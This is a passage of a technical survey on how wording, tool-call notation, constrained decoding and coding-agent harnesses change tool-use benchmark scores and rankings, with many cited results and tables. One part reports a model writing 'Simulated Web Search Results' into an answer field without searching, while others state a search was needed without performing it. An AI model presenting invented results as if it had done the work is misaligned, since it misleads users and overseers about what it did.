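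Some of the wordings discouraged tool calls by accident. One told the model to respond with only the option letter, and a model that follows this literally can't call a tool. Qwen2.5-72B, which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested separately, called a tool in at most 3% of molecule questions under this wording and in at least 61% under the others. Once they removed the answer-format instruction, it called a tool every time.

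The native interface helped in some cases but not all. The table shows the number of comparisons in which tools detectably widened the spread for Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B. The baseline is the fixed readout for molecules, graphs and music, and reasoning without tools for tables and mathematics.

| Domain | Plain-text tools | Native interface |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 10 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
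| Graphs | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Music | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Tables | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Mathematics | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

With the native interface, all three models called a tool on every molecule question, whatever the wording. But familiar syntax isn't the only way to get consistent calls. On molecule questions, a different plain-text description of the tools raised call frequency to at least 94% for Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B, and also left no detected widening.

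A native tool-call format can raise a model's score while making its use of tools less consistent. On tables, where a tool returns only a value that the model must then use in a calculation, Mistral called the tool 28% to 90% of the time with the native interface, depending on the wording, a wider range than with plain text. Its accuracy still rose from 0.46 with plain text to 0.63 with the native interface.

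With plain-text tools, 4 of the 15 pairs of models changed order on molecules, 4 on music and 2 on mathematics. A pair counted as changing order only if each model led by more than 5 points under some wording. No pair changed order under the fixed readout or with reasoning alone. Choosing the best model under one wording and then using it under the others lowered accuracy by only 3 points on music and by less than 1 point elsewhere.

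These numbers depend on the five wordings. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried ten wordings on three of the models, the molecule spread with tools grew by a median factor of 2.88, so 0.17 is not an upper limit. They describe their counts of widened comparisons as exploratory, and finding no widening in 12 comparisons doesn't rule it out.

Extending either study to the strongest models is also risky. Liu and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters or more called tools consistently on molecules and graphs, which suggests that the problem shrinks with size, but the older 72-billion-parameter model was the least consistent. Thinking mode also matters. They ran Qwen3-8B with it off, and turning it on cut the share of molecule questions in which the model called a tool from 84% to 12%.

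Rewording a request can also change a ranking because of how answers are graded. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, rephrased 200 BFCL requests and tested nine models, most of them from 2024. Every model's score fell, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from eighth place to second. But 70–90% of the errors were mismatched argument values, and Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor attribute most of the failures to the evaluation. In one case, they changed "Miami, Florida" to "Miami, FL" in the request, and the models copied the new spelling, which wasn't in the answer key. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski mostly avoid this problem by grading the final answer.

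### Notations that save tokens

JSON's quotation marks, braces and repeated field names use up tokens, so developers have proposed shorter notations. *Notation Matters* tests two of them, TOON and TRON, against JSON. TOON writes lists of similar records as tables, and TRON defines a record's fields once and reuses them. A two-day forecast looks like this:

```
JSON
{"forecast": [{"day": 1, "high": 22}, {"day": 2, "high": 19}]}

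TOON
forecast[2]{day,high}:
  1,22
  2,19

TRON
class A: day,high
{"forecast":[A(1,22),A(2,19)]}
```

The study covers four benchmarks and five model configurations, all with prompted formats, because native interfaces write calls only as JSON. In one experiment, the tool definitions and results used the new notation, but the models still wrote their calls in JSON. On BFCL, each notation had a different leader:

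| Model | JSON | TOON | TRON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 93.3 | 63.1 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 93.0 | 90.2 | 66.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 88.8 | 52.7 | 82.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 85.5 | 81.5 | 76.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 82.7 | 51.1 | 42.3 |

Mistral leads Llama 4 Scout by 3.3 points in JSON but trails it by 28.8 in TOON, a shift of 32 points. The two Qwen3 rows are the same model with and without reasoning. Reasoning makes almost no difference in JSON but adds 27 points in TOON. *Notation Matters* suggests that reasoning lets the model work out an unfamiliar layout before it answers. That can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek's model also reasons and lost more than 30 points.

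When the models had to write their calls in the new notation as well, most scored close to zero on questions that need several calls at once. Changing the format can also hide differences between models as well as exaggerate them. Mistral, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 with reasoning all scored between 55.9 and 57.7 on BFCL in TOON, although their JSON scores ranged from 85.5 to 93.0.

In pilot runs, the prompt asked for labelled text with a TOON or TRON block after the label "Action Input". Models kept putting JSON there instead, probably because JSON so often appears in that position in their training data. The final prompts therefore asked for the entire reply as a single document in the new notation. An evaluator who kept the pilot prompt and used a strict parser would have measured mainly how strongly each model associates that label with JSON.

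Failed calls can also cancel the token savings. In a multi-turn task, a call the parser can't read leads to another round of reasoning, which goes into the history and makes every later prompt longer. On the MCP-Universe benchmark, Qwen3-32B used 41% more tokens with TOON calls than with JSON, with reasoning on or off.

The parser also needed fixes because it initially rejected the reasoning blocks that Qwen3 and DeepSeek put before their answers and the code fences that Llama 4 Scout put around its answers. Without the fixes, whole sets of results would have been zero. Even with them, Llama 4 Scout scored 0.0 on the MCPToolBench++ benchmark in every notation, including JSON, because it didn't follow the prompt's protocol.

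Unfamiliar notation can also raise scores. On the same benchmark, Mistral gained 13 points when it read TOON and 17 when it read TRON. *Notation Matters* suggests that shorter prompts may help by leaving fewer distractions, but doesn't test this. The losses also might not recur in models trained on many formats, such as the one described in *Muse Glimmer 30B*.

### One instruction, opposite effects

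A reversal doesn't require an exotic notation. Chen, Chen and Kong (2026), in *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, used ordinary JSON and a scorer that expected the function's name under the key "name". If a model wrote "function" or "function_name" instead, the call failed even when the tool and arguments were right. They ran 300 BFCL questions without a format instruction, with a BFCL-style instruction that specified the keys, and with a more concise one:

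| Model | No format instruction | BFCL-style instruction | Concise instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0 | 72.3 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.3 | 67.3 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.7 | 60.7 | 69.7 |

The 32B model leads the 8B model from the same family by 19.7 points without an instruction but trails it by 11.6 with the BFCL-style instruction, a swing of 31.3 points. These results come from single runs on a local scorer, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce a swing this large on 300 questions.

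Chen and colleagues then rescored the same outputs and accepted any of the usual key names. The 8B model's gain from the BFCL-style instruction shrank from 14.3 points to 4.7, so most of it had come from using the expected key. The 32B model's loss stayed at 17.0 points, so key names can't explain it, and a more tolerant scorer would not have restored the original order.

The effect was even larger for Llama 3.1 70B, which gained 65 points from a format instruction alone. An instruction that helps on one benchmark can hurt on another. In API-Bank, an older test of tool use, calls are written in square brackets, with the arguments in parentheses after the function's name. The JSON instruction that suited BFCL lowered API-Bank scores by 19.4 to 54.8 points.

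### Native and prompted modes on the same questions

BFCL allows a more direct comparison because it has both a prompting mode and a function-calling mode. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs*, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B scored higher in prompting mode in every category, much like the Llama 3.1 entries on the official leaderboard in 2024. For GPT-5 nano, prompting was clearly better on simple questions, and function calling was much better in multi-turn conversations. Judging by the raw results, this may be because GPT-5 nano often solved easy mathematics questions without calling the tool, which BFCL counts as a failure even when the answer is correct.

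*Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026) compared native tool calling with prompting for Qwen models across many tasks. Native calling did better in 117 comparisons and prompting in 90, a difference that was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.118). These counts don't measure the size of each difference, so there could still be large gains for some models and large losses for others.

### Newer commercial models

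That is what happened in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, which tested 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models released between November 2024 and July 2026. Each model answered 309 BFCL questions in two ways. It either made JSON calls through the company's own interface or wrote a short Python script that called the same functions. The averages were nearly equal, 78.6% for JSON and 77.0% for scripts, but individual models moved a long way:

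| Model | JSON calls | Python scripts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4 | 87.7 | +1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9 | 87.4 | +6.5 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 55.0 | −26.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3 | 55.0 | −24.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 81.9 | +2.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2 | 82.8 | +10.6 |

Switching from JSON calls to scripts drops GPT-4o from a tie for fourth place to a tie for last and raises GPT-5.6-Sol from 12th to 7th. The difference between their scores shifts by 37.5 points in GPT-5.6-Sol's favor. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini get the same score with JSON calls but differ by 27 points with scripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first in both formats.

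The large losses come from a trivial error: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini wrote the two characters `\n` where a script needed a real line break, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. This caused a Python syntax error, so the question scored zero. Replacing those characters with line breaks and rerunning the saved scripts would show whether the models chose the right functions.

The paper links success with scripts to newer model generations, but an evaluator can't infer a model's reliability in a format from its release date. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, made the error that GPT-5 nano, from August 2025, avoided.

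Native JSON calls can also fail when a task needs many at once. Claude Sonnet 5 made every call when a task needed up to 70, but its accuracy fell to 75% at 72 calls and 0% at 100. With a script it still made all 100, and GPT-5.6-Sol made all 100 in JSON. A benchmark using JSON calls would rate the two models equal if it stopped at 70 calls, but at 100 it would give Sonnet 5 a score of 0% on a task the model can complete with a script.

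System prompts affect commercial models as well. *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* (2026), a benchmark of geographical and environmental tasks, compared two versions of its prompt. The newer one raised Claude Haiku 4.5 from 25.8% to 48.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30.1% to 41.9%, so Gemini went from leading by 4.3 points to trailing by 6.5. Each result comes from a single run, and the 95% interval for Gemini with the newer prompt runs from 39.8% to 56.3%, so the new order could be due to chance. Both gains are larger than any gap between neighbours on the benchmark's leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 30.1% with the newer prompt but 85% when the scorer gave partial credit. The paper attributes this discrepancy to a mismatch in tool-call format and marks it for checking.

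## Does forcing valid syntax remove the problem?

Evaluators can prevent many format errors with constrained decoding, in which the server blocks any next token that would break the required syntax. But a call with valid syntax can still be wrong, and a badly chosen constraint can stop a model from calling tools at all.

### One masked step

Take the arguments for the three-day Paris forecast. The schema requires text for the location and an integer for the days. A grammar engine first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may follow what. In simplified form:

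```
ARGUMENTS → {"location": TEXT, "days": INTEGER}
TEXT      → quotation mark, characters, quotation mark
INTEGER   → one or more digits
```

Suppose the model has written `{"location": "Paris, France", "days": ` so far. According to the grammar, an integer must come next. The engine marks the tokens that could begin one, and the server sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which gives it a probability of zero. The remaining probabilities then scale up until they add up to 1:

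```
new p(token) = p(token) / (sum of p over all allowed tokens)   if the token is allowed
new p(token) = 0                                               otherwise
```

With invented probabilities, and only four tokens in play:

| Next token | Before masking | Allowed? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| `3` | 0.36 | Yes | 0.90 |
| `three` | 0.10 | No | 0 |
| `7` | 0.04 | Yes | 0.10 |

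The server picks a token from the last column, the engine moves to the next position in the grammar, and the process repeats. The XGrammar engine saves time by working out in advance which tokens each position always accepts or always rejects, so it checks only the rest during generation (Li, Dong and colleagues, *XGrammar-2*, 2026).

Here the mask prevented a quoted integer, the type error that Llama 3.1 often made in BFCL. It also raised the probability of 7 from 4% to 10%. The schema doesn't specify how many days the user wanted, so a request for a seven-day forecast is just as valid under it.

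### Valid calls that are wrong

Constrained decoding guarantees that a tool call parses and fits the schema, as long as the model doesn't run out of tokens before finishing it. The model can still choose the wrong tool, fill in the wrong values or make the wrong decision about whether to call a tool.

The benefit of forcing valid syntax depends on how many malformed calls the model was making. On BFCL version 4, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a schema constraint added 0.0 points for the Llama and Mistral models, whose calls were already valid. MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026), a blog post from the engine's developers, reports that constraints made every call valid for four models on BFCL version 3 and also raised the share of correct calls, especially for smaller models. These results are compatible because a constraint can fix a call whose only error is its syntax.

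The errors that remain after forcing valid syntax are harder to notice. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples from BFCL's live questions. Without a constraint, one call failed because the model miscapitalized an argument's name. With the constraint, every call fit the schema, but the official scorer still rejected some, including one that left out an optional argument the model could have inferred from the request.

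Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found a case where enforcing a schema seemed to make calls worse. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, had to turn 200 requests into calendar events. It got 91.5% of the calls right when the prompt merely asked for JSON, but only 48.0% when the server enforced the schema. All the calls were valid in both conditions. For example, when asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the constrained model scheduled 180 minutes.

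In 102 of the 104 errors under the constraint, only the duration was wrong. A general loss of ability would probably have caused more varied errors. Masking invalid tokens is also an unlikely cause, because the model was already writing valid calls, so a mask that removed only invalid tokens would have changed very little. A more likely cause is a further restriction, such as a fixed order or spacing of the fields, or another difference between the two setups.

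Some graders would miss this failure. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) gives half of a function call's marks for choosing the right function and half for including the required parameters, so Leo's three-hour meeting would get full marks.

A constraint can also take away the option of not calling a tool. If the grammar allows only the names of declared tools, a model must fail every BFCL question where the right answer is no call, so the grammar needs an explicit "no tool" option. Even with that option, a fair test is difficult because the grammar also determines where the reply ends. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) therefore uses the same prompt in three conditions: a free reply of up to 256 tokens, a free reply that stops after the first line, and a first line limited to a fixed list of choices. Comparing the last two separates the effect of the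 constraint from the effect of a shorter reply.

### Moonshot's Enforcer

Moonshot's own service uses a component called the Enforcer to stop Kimi K2 from calling undeclared tools, according to vLLM's article on the Kimi K2 repairs.

Suppose a conversation once included the image generator `img_gen`, but the current request declares only `search` and `fetch`. When it writes a tool's name, the model might give `img_gen` a probability of 90%, `search` 8% and `fetch` 2%. The Enforcer removes `img_gen` and scales `search` up to 80% and `fetch` to 20%. The bare model would usually make an invalid call, but the service would usually make a valid call to `search`, which the model had given a probability of only 8%.

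This can raise schema accuracy without improving the model's judgement, while Moonshot's F1 score, which ignores the choice of tool, need not change.

A customer choosing a service has good reason to test it with the Enforcer on, because that is how the customer will use it. But if an evaluator tests one model through such a service and runs another from its weights alone, invalid calls count against only the second model, because the software prevents the first from making them. The evaluator also has to know which options were on. Claude, for example, has an optional strict tool use setting that guarantees that tool names and inputs fit the schema. vLLM had no equivalent of the Enforcer at the time of the Kimi K2 repairs, but by July 2026 it could constrain tool calls in Kimi K3's own format, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026).

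### When an answer schema blocks the tools

Many applications need both tool calls and a final answer that follows a fixed JSON schema. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) investigated a business system whose model stopped calling tools whenever the answer schema was active. They tested GPT-5.4-mini and six open-weight models: gpt-oss-20b, Nemotron 3 Super and four Qwen models with 35 to 397 billion parameters.

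| Condition | Measure | Open-weight models | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools only | Runs with a tool call | 100% | 100% |
| Tools and answer schema | Runs with a tool call | 0% | 100% |
| Answer schema only | Valid JSON answers | 80–100% | 100% |

The main comparison ran a single prompt five times per condition. The prompt told the model to search the web and a knowledge base, then analyze an inquiry from a lighting importer. Li and colleagues also ran more than 200 other queries on one model, Qwen3.6-35B, with both tools and schema, and again recorded no calls.

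The paper traces the cause through the SGLang server's code. The server compiled the answer schema into a mask and applied it from the first token, so the reply had to begin with a brace. This blocked Qwen's tool calls, which begin with a tag. The tag's opening angle bracket can appear in JSON inside a quoted string, though there it would be part of the answer's text. The paper therefore slightly overstates its case in claiming that the bracket can't appear anywhere in JSON.

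The mask explains why other remedies failed. The rate stayed at 0% with schemas of one to three fields, with explicit instructions to use the tools, with the server setting that requires a tool call, and after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, but the server then sets the probabilities of blocked tokens to zero.

Li and colleagues also suggest that models may prioritize satisfying a schema over taking action. Their experiment can't test this, because the mask would produce a rate of 0% whatever the model would otherwise output. For the same reason, five runs are enough to show the fault but provide little information about the models. Repeating the test on vLLM adds only limited evidence, since both servers used XGrammar. With GPT-5.4-mini, OpenAI's service may apply the schema only to the final answer, but outsiders can't inspect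 the service.

In an evaluation, this fault could be mistaken for several kinds of bad behavior. gpt-oss-20b filled in the answer with empty lists. Qwen3.5-122B wrote "Simulated Web Search Results" in a field meant for the buyer's background. In some replies, the model filled in a field stating that a search was needed but did not search. An evaluator who added the answer schema only to make grading easier might conclude that the models were lazy or dishonest, even though the server had made tool calls impossible.

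The proposed remedy uses two passes. The model first runs with tools but no answer schema, and the harness collects the results. It then runs again with the results and the schema but no tools. In the business system, this raised the share of sessions with a tool call from 0% to 100%, with five to eight calls per session, and every answer was still valid JSON. The second pass requires an extra model call and more input tokens. Another option is a grammar that permits either a tool call or the final answer. NVIDIA's Dynamo documentation describes a setting that allows tool calls together with structured output.

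### The dispute over reasoning

By 2024, researchers were arguing about whether format restrictions make models reason worse. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested small models of the time and found that stricter formats generally lowered scores on reasoning tasks. On school mathematics problems, Claude 3 Haiku averaged 87.0% when the prompt asked for JSON and 23.4% when it also specified a schema, although the second figure varied greatly with the wording. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to join the last letters of several words with JSON mode on, every reply put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not help. Restrictions sometimes improved classification, where the model only has to pick from a list.

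In *Say What You Mean*, Will Kurt of dottxt, which sells structured generation, objected that the comparison was unfair. Kurt pointed out that one of the prompts for the restricted runs included the instruction that the model "must use the tool" but didn't name a tool or mention JSON. Kurt reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and constrained output scored slightly higher than unconstrained output on all three: 78% to 77%, 77% to 73%, and 44% to 41%.

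Kurt also rescored saved replies to the letter puzzle from the original study's unrestricted condition. A strict text search found the right answer in 35% of them, the study's own parser (a second language model) in 57%, and a looser text search in 61%. The choice of parser moved the score by up to 26 points, far more than the constraint did in any of Kurt's reruns.

Neither side had separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of the mask that enforces it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) did this by running the same prompts with and without the mask. Across six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, compared with 1.6 for the mask. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it without the mask. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer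 in a second call recovered most of the loss.

So Tam and colleagues were right that structured output can reduce accuracy, but the decoder was probably not the main cause, and Kurt was right to look at the prompts. The loss also varies between models. Three of the four commercial models in the 2026 study lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format without enforcing it. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (2026) found no causal effect on GPT-4o's answers in 43 of 48 scenarios. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in every format, while the smaller Haiku lost 36 points. When a task is easy for a model, the model seems to have enough capacity left for the formatting.

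Lee and colleagues caution against applying their results to function calling, where the syntax is part of a correct answer. A model can also do most of its reasoning before the tool call starts, if the template and the grammar allow it.

### Constraints in a foreign format

A mask restricts which tokens the model can write, but it doesn't teach the model a notation. Suppose a model about to call a tool gives its native opening marker a probability of 98%. If the grammar allows only plain JSON, the server has to choose from the remaining 2%. The model then continues from an opening that was rare in training, and it may be worse at filling in the rest of the call.

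*The Format Tax* gives the clearest example, on mathematics problems. With a mask that enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%, while the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% on the same prompt. The newer model often wrote a placeholder where the answer belonged, such as a statement that it would solve the problem by algebra. Asking for XML without enforcing it lowered the newer model's score by only 2.7 points on average. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training for structured output concentrated on JSON. This is only one model and the task involved no tools, but it shows that enforcing a format can greatly reduce accuracy even when every output is valid.

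Constraining a model to a format other than its own can also cause the parser to miss tool calls. In May 2026, alexeldeib (2026) reported such a fault in vLLM's handling of Kimi K2 and K2.6. When a request required a tool call, vLLM could constrain the model to generic JSON, but the Kimi parser looked for the model's native markers and might not find the call. The diagnostic test of requiring a tool call could therefore fail on a server that handles ordinary calls correctly.

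The alternative is to constrain the model's native tool-call format. XGrammar describes each format with a "structural tag". For DeepSeek-V4, the tag leaves reasoning and replies as free text and does not force a tool call. When the model writes the marker that opens its tool calls, the mask switches on, and the model must name a declared tool and write its arguments in DeepSeek's own parameter blocks. MLC supplies built-in tags for DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6, gpt-oss and other common models.

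### One specification for grammar and parser

A grammar engine needs information about which markers open a call, how the model writes arguments and where reasoning may appear. A parser needs the same information to read the finished text. Rémi Louf observes on The Typical Set that teams work this out independently, often by studying chat templates, and release their code on different schedules. With ten models and four serving programs, that could mean 40 parsers, plus the work in each grammar engine.

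Louf proposes one machine-readable specification per model, which both the grammar engine and the parser would use. Developers could keep their different notations. When a model's format changed, someone would update the specification, not the software. This would have prevented the mismatch in vLLM's forced Kimi calls, because the mask and the parser would have used the same markers.

Parts of this already exist. Structural tags describe a format for generation, and Hugging Face's response templates describe one for parsing. But the two are separate, so correcting one doesn't automatically correct the other.

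Mistakes in a shared specification could also go unnoticed. If it described the wrong notation for a model, the mask would force the model to write that notation and the parser would read it, so the logs would show no parsing errors. The only symptom might be a lower score. An evaluator would still have to compare the specification with the format the model learned in training.

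## Do the same problems arise in coding agents?

A coding agent is a language model in a harness that lets it read files, change them and run commands. Its tool calls pass through the same kinds of template and parser as simpler calls, such as a weather request, but they often contain a second format inside the first. The model has to describe each change it makes to a file, and different harnesses require different formats for that description. A call can therefore parse correctly and still fail because the edit inside it is in the wrong format.

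Here is a one-line change to a weather program in two common shapes:

```
String replacement
{"file_path": "weather.py",
 "old_string": "days = 3",
 "new_string": "days = 7"}

Patch
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: weather.py
@@
-days = 3
+days = 7
*** End Patch
```

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files by string replacement. The model must copy the old text exactly, including the indentation, and the tool normally rejects the edit if that text occurs more than once. OpenAI's Codex uses patches, which mark removed lines with a minus and added lines with a plus. A model can also edit a file with a shell command instead, such as `sed -i 's/days = 3/days = 7/' weather.py`.

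A model may have learned only one of these formats in training. For example, gpt-oss kept calling Codex's `apply_patch` in a harness that did not define it.

### Changing only the edit tool

The cleanest evidence on edit formats comes from *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Bölük, 2026), which changed only the harness's edit tool. For each of 180 tasks, Bölük took a file from React, a JavaScript library, and introduced a small bug, such as a flipped true-or-false value. The model got a plain-English description of the bug and had to restore the file. Sixteen models attempted every task three times with each of three tools: patches, string replacement and Bölük's own "hashline" format. Hashline adds a short tag to every line the model reads, so the model can specify which lines to change without copying them.

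Patches were the worst format for nearly every model. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time, and GLM-4.7's failed 46.2%. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7% of the tasks with patches and 68.3% with hashline. The bugs were simple and only the edit format changed, so most of that 62-point gap must come from difficulty writing the edit in the required format. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) suggests that patches are hard for models because they break code into fragments that are unnatural to write.

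The test may be unfair to OpenAI's models, though. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Improving 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon. Only the Harness Changed* pointed out that Codex uses constrained decoding for its patches, and that the two Codex models were the only ones to do worse with hashline. If Bölük's harness didn't constrain decoding, those models had to write their usual patch format without the help they normally get.

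Some harnesses choose the edit tool to suit the model. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, Aider has 13 edit formats, and OpenCode switches between string replacement and patches. An evaluator who runs two models in OpenCode may therefore have given them different edit tools without knowing it.

### Invented fields in a nested edit tool

Pi, a small open-source coding agent, has an edit tool that accepts several replacements in one call, so its arguments contain a list. In July 2026, Armin Ronacher, in *Better Models*, reported that two of Anthropic's newest models at the time, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added fields that Pi had never defined:

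```
{"path": "weather.py",
 "edits": [{"oldText": "days = 3",
            "newText": "days = 7",
            "requireUnique": true}]}
```

Pi's schema has no `requireUnique`, so Pi rejected the call and prompted the model to retry. Other invented fields included `matchCase`, `notes`, `cost` and `oldText2`. In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were byte-for-byte correct. Older Claude models didn't make this error, and neither did the Codex models that Ronacher tested.

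The failure depended heavily on context. A fresh request to edit a file never triggered it, and Ronacher could reproduce it only with transcripts from another user, Petr Baudis. When Opus 4.8 continued Baudis's session, about 20% of attempts failed. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the rate, and Anthropic's strict mode, which constrains the arguments to the schema, eliminated the failures. These rates come from one session, so they are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in general use.

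The effect on a score depends on what the benchmark counts. A grader that checks single calls against a schema would give zero for a correct edit if the call didn't match the schema. In a full coding task, the model sees the error and usually tries again. If each attempt independently had a 20% chance of failing, three attempts in a row would fail 0.8% of the time. The true figure could be higher, because a rejected call stays in the history, where the model may copy it. Even when the task succeeds, retries use turns and tokens. In Bölük's test, Grok 4 Fast wrote 61% fewer output tokens once it stopped getting stuck retrying.

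### Did a forgiving harness cause it?

Ronacher's explanation is a hypothesis about training, which outsiders can't inspect. Claude Code's own edit tool has a flat schema with a path, an old string, a new string and an optional `replace_all`. Claude Code also repairs a good deal of malformed input by accepting alternative field names, converting types and silently dropping unknown fields. If Anthropic trains its models in Claude Code or something like it, a call with a stray field still completes the task and earns the reward, so training doesn't discourage stray fields.

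The hypothesis also explains why the names vary so much. A model familiar with Claude Code's tool may have learned that an edit can end with one optional field. In Pi's format it has no learned name for that field, so it makes up a new one each time. The invented names appear just after the model closes a long string of replacement text, where it must either end the object or start another field.

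Other developers' reports make parts of this explanation plausible. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in the same harness that the developer ships to customers. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model trained in a single harness often learns to solve tasks only under that harness's conventions. Neither report tests whether a harness that repairs errors teaches a model to make them. The timing also fits, since only the newer Claude models failed, but they differ from the older ones in many other ways.

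Several experiments would help to test the hypothesis:

- **Vary the shape and the names separately.** Rerun the saved sessions with four edit tools, flat or nested, each with Claude Code's field names or Pi's. If familiarity matters, Claude Code's exact tool should produce the fewest stray fields. If nesting is the trouble, both nested tools should fail, whatever the names.
- **Offer a real optional field.** Add `replace_all` to each of Pi's edits. If the model expects an optional field at that point, it should use this one and mostly stop inventing others.
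- **Train with and without repairs.** Take two copies of an open model and train them in harnesses that differ only in whether they reject unknown fields or drop them. The hypothesis predicts more stray fields from the copy whose harness dropped them.

The training experiment is the only one of these that directly tests the effect of forgiveness. A positive result would show that the mechanism can work, but not that it explains Opus 4.8's behavior.

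Willison (2026) asked whether harnesses like Pi should now include several edit tools and use whichever suits the user's model. That would probably help users, but model families, which already use different templates, would then also be compared using different edit tools.

### Three harnesses and 50 tasks

The edit tool is only one part of a harness. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three complete open-source harnesses using two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5. Each model attempted the same 50 tasks in each harness, drawn from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work.

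| Harness | Qwen: tasks solved | MiniMax: tasks solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |

Changing the harness moved each model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40.

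It would be a mistake to conclude that harnesses barely affect pass rates, because 50 tasks can't rule out fairly large effects. Each task is worth 2 points. Since both harnesses attempt the same tasks, only the tasks on which they disagree affect the difference between them. If one harness alone solves *b* tasks, the other alone solves *c*, and there are *n* in total, then

```
difference     = (b − c) / n
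standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n
```

If Goose alone solves 3 of the 50 tasks and OpenCode alone solves 4, the difference is −2 points with a standard error of 5.3 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −12 to +8. Vats and Golev report the same interval for these two harnesses with Qwen. Their result is compatible with no effect and with a 10-point disadvantage for Goose, which is large enough to reorder many leaderboards. With MiniMax, where the difference was 8 points, the interval runs from −18 to 0. Narrowing such an interval to 5 points either side would take more than 200 tasks at the same rate of disagreement between the harnesses. The paper's tables also differ from each other by up to two solved tasks (4 points) for the same harness and model.

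The token gap is far too large to be chance, but differences in how tokens were counted may explain part of it. With Qwen, Goose's figures work out to about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or roughly 750 per turn over an average of 18 turns. That is implausibly low, since a harness normally resends the whole prompt on every turn, so Goose's total may leave some tokens out. Vats and Golev list token accounting among the likely causes. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, whose totals they calculated in the same way, differ by a factor of only 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

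### Agents with only a shell

If edit tools cause trouble, a harness can leave them out. mini-swe-agent, a program of about 100 lines, lets the model do everything through shell commands. The model still has to write each command in a format the harness can parse, but it doesn't have to follow an edit schema.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, compared it with two harnesses that have separate tools for reading, searching and editing. They used 642 software tasks and three open-weight models, so their results are much more precise than those from 50 tasks:

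| Model | mini-swe-agent (shell only) | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored at most one percentage point lower without edit tools. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for differences, but the gap was also small on the 51 hardest tasks, where each model's shell-only result was within one task of its best. Inkling's lowest score was in Pi, which has an edit tool. The study varied whole harnesses rather than individual tools, so it can't show whether the edit tool caused the low score.

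But shell-only harnesses don't suit every model. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested Qwen3-32B, an older and weaker model, on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 29.0% of the tasks in the OpenHands harness but only 8.0% in the shell-only mini-swe-agent. An evaluator who chooses a shell-only harness to be neutral may therefore favour models that are good at working in a shell.

### Which losses come from syntax?

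Thangarajah and colleagues also tested four models that other developers had fine-tuned for coding, two of them on recordings of work in OpenHands. One of those two, SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, shows a syntax failure next to losses of another kind:

| Harness | Qwen3-32B | SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 29.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Code | 23.2% | 44.2% |
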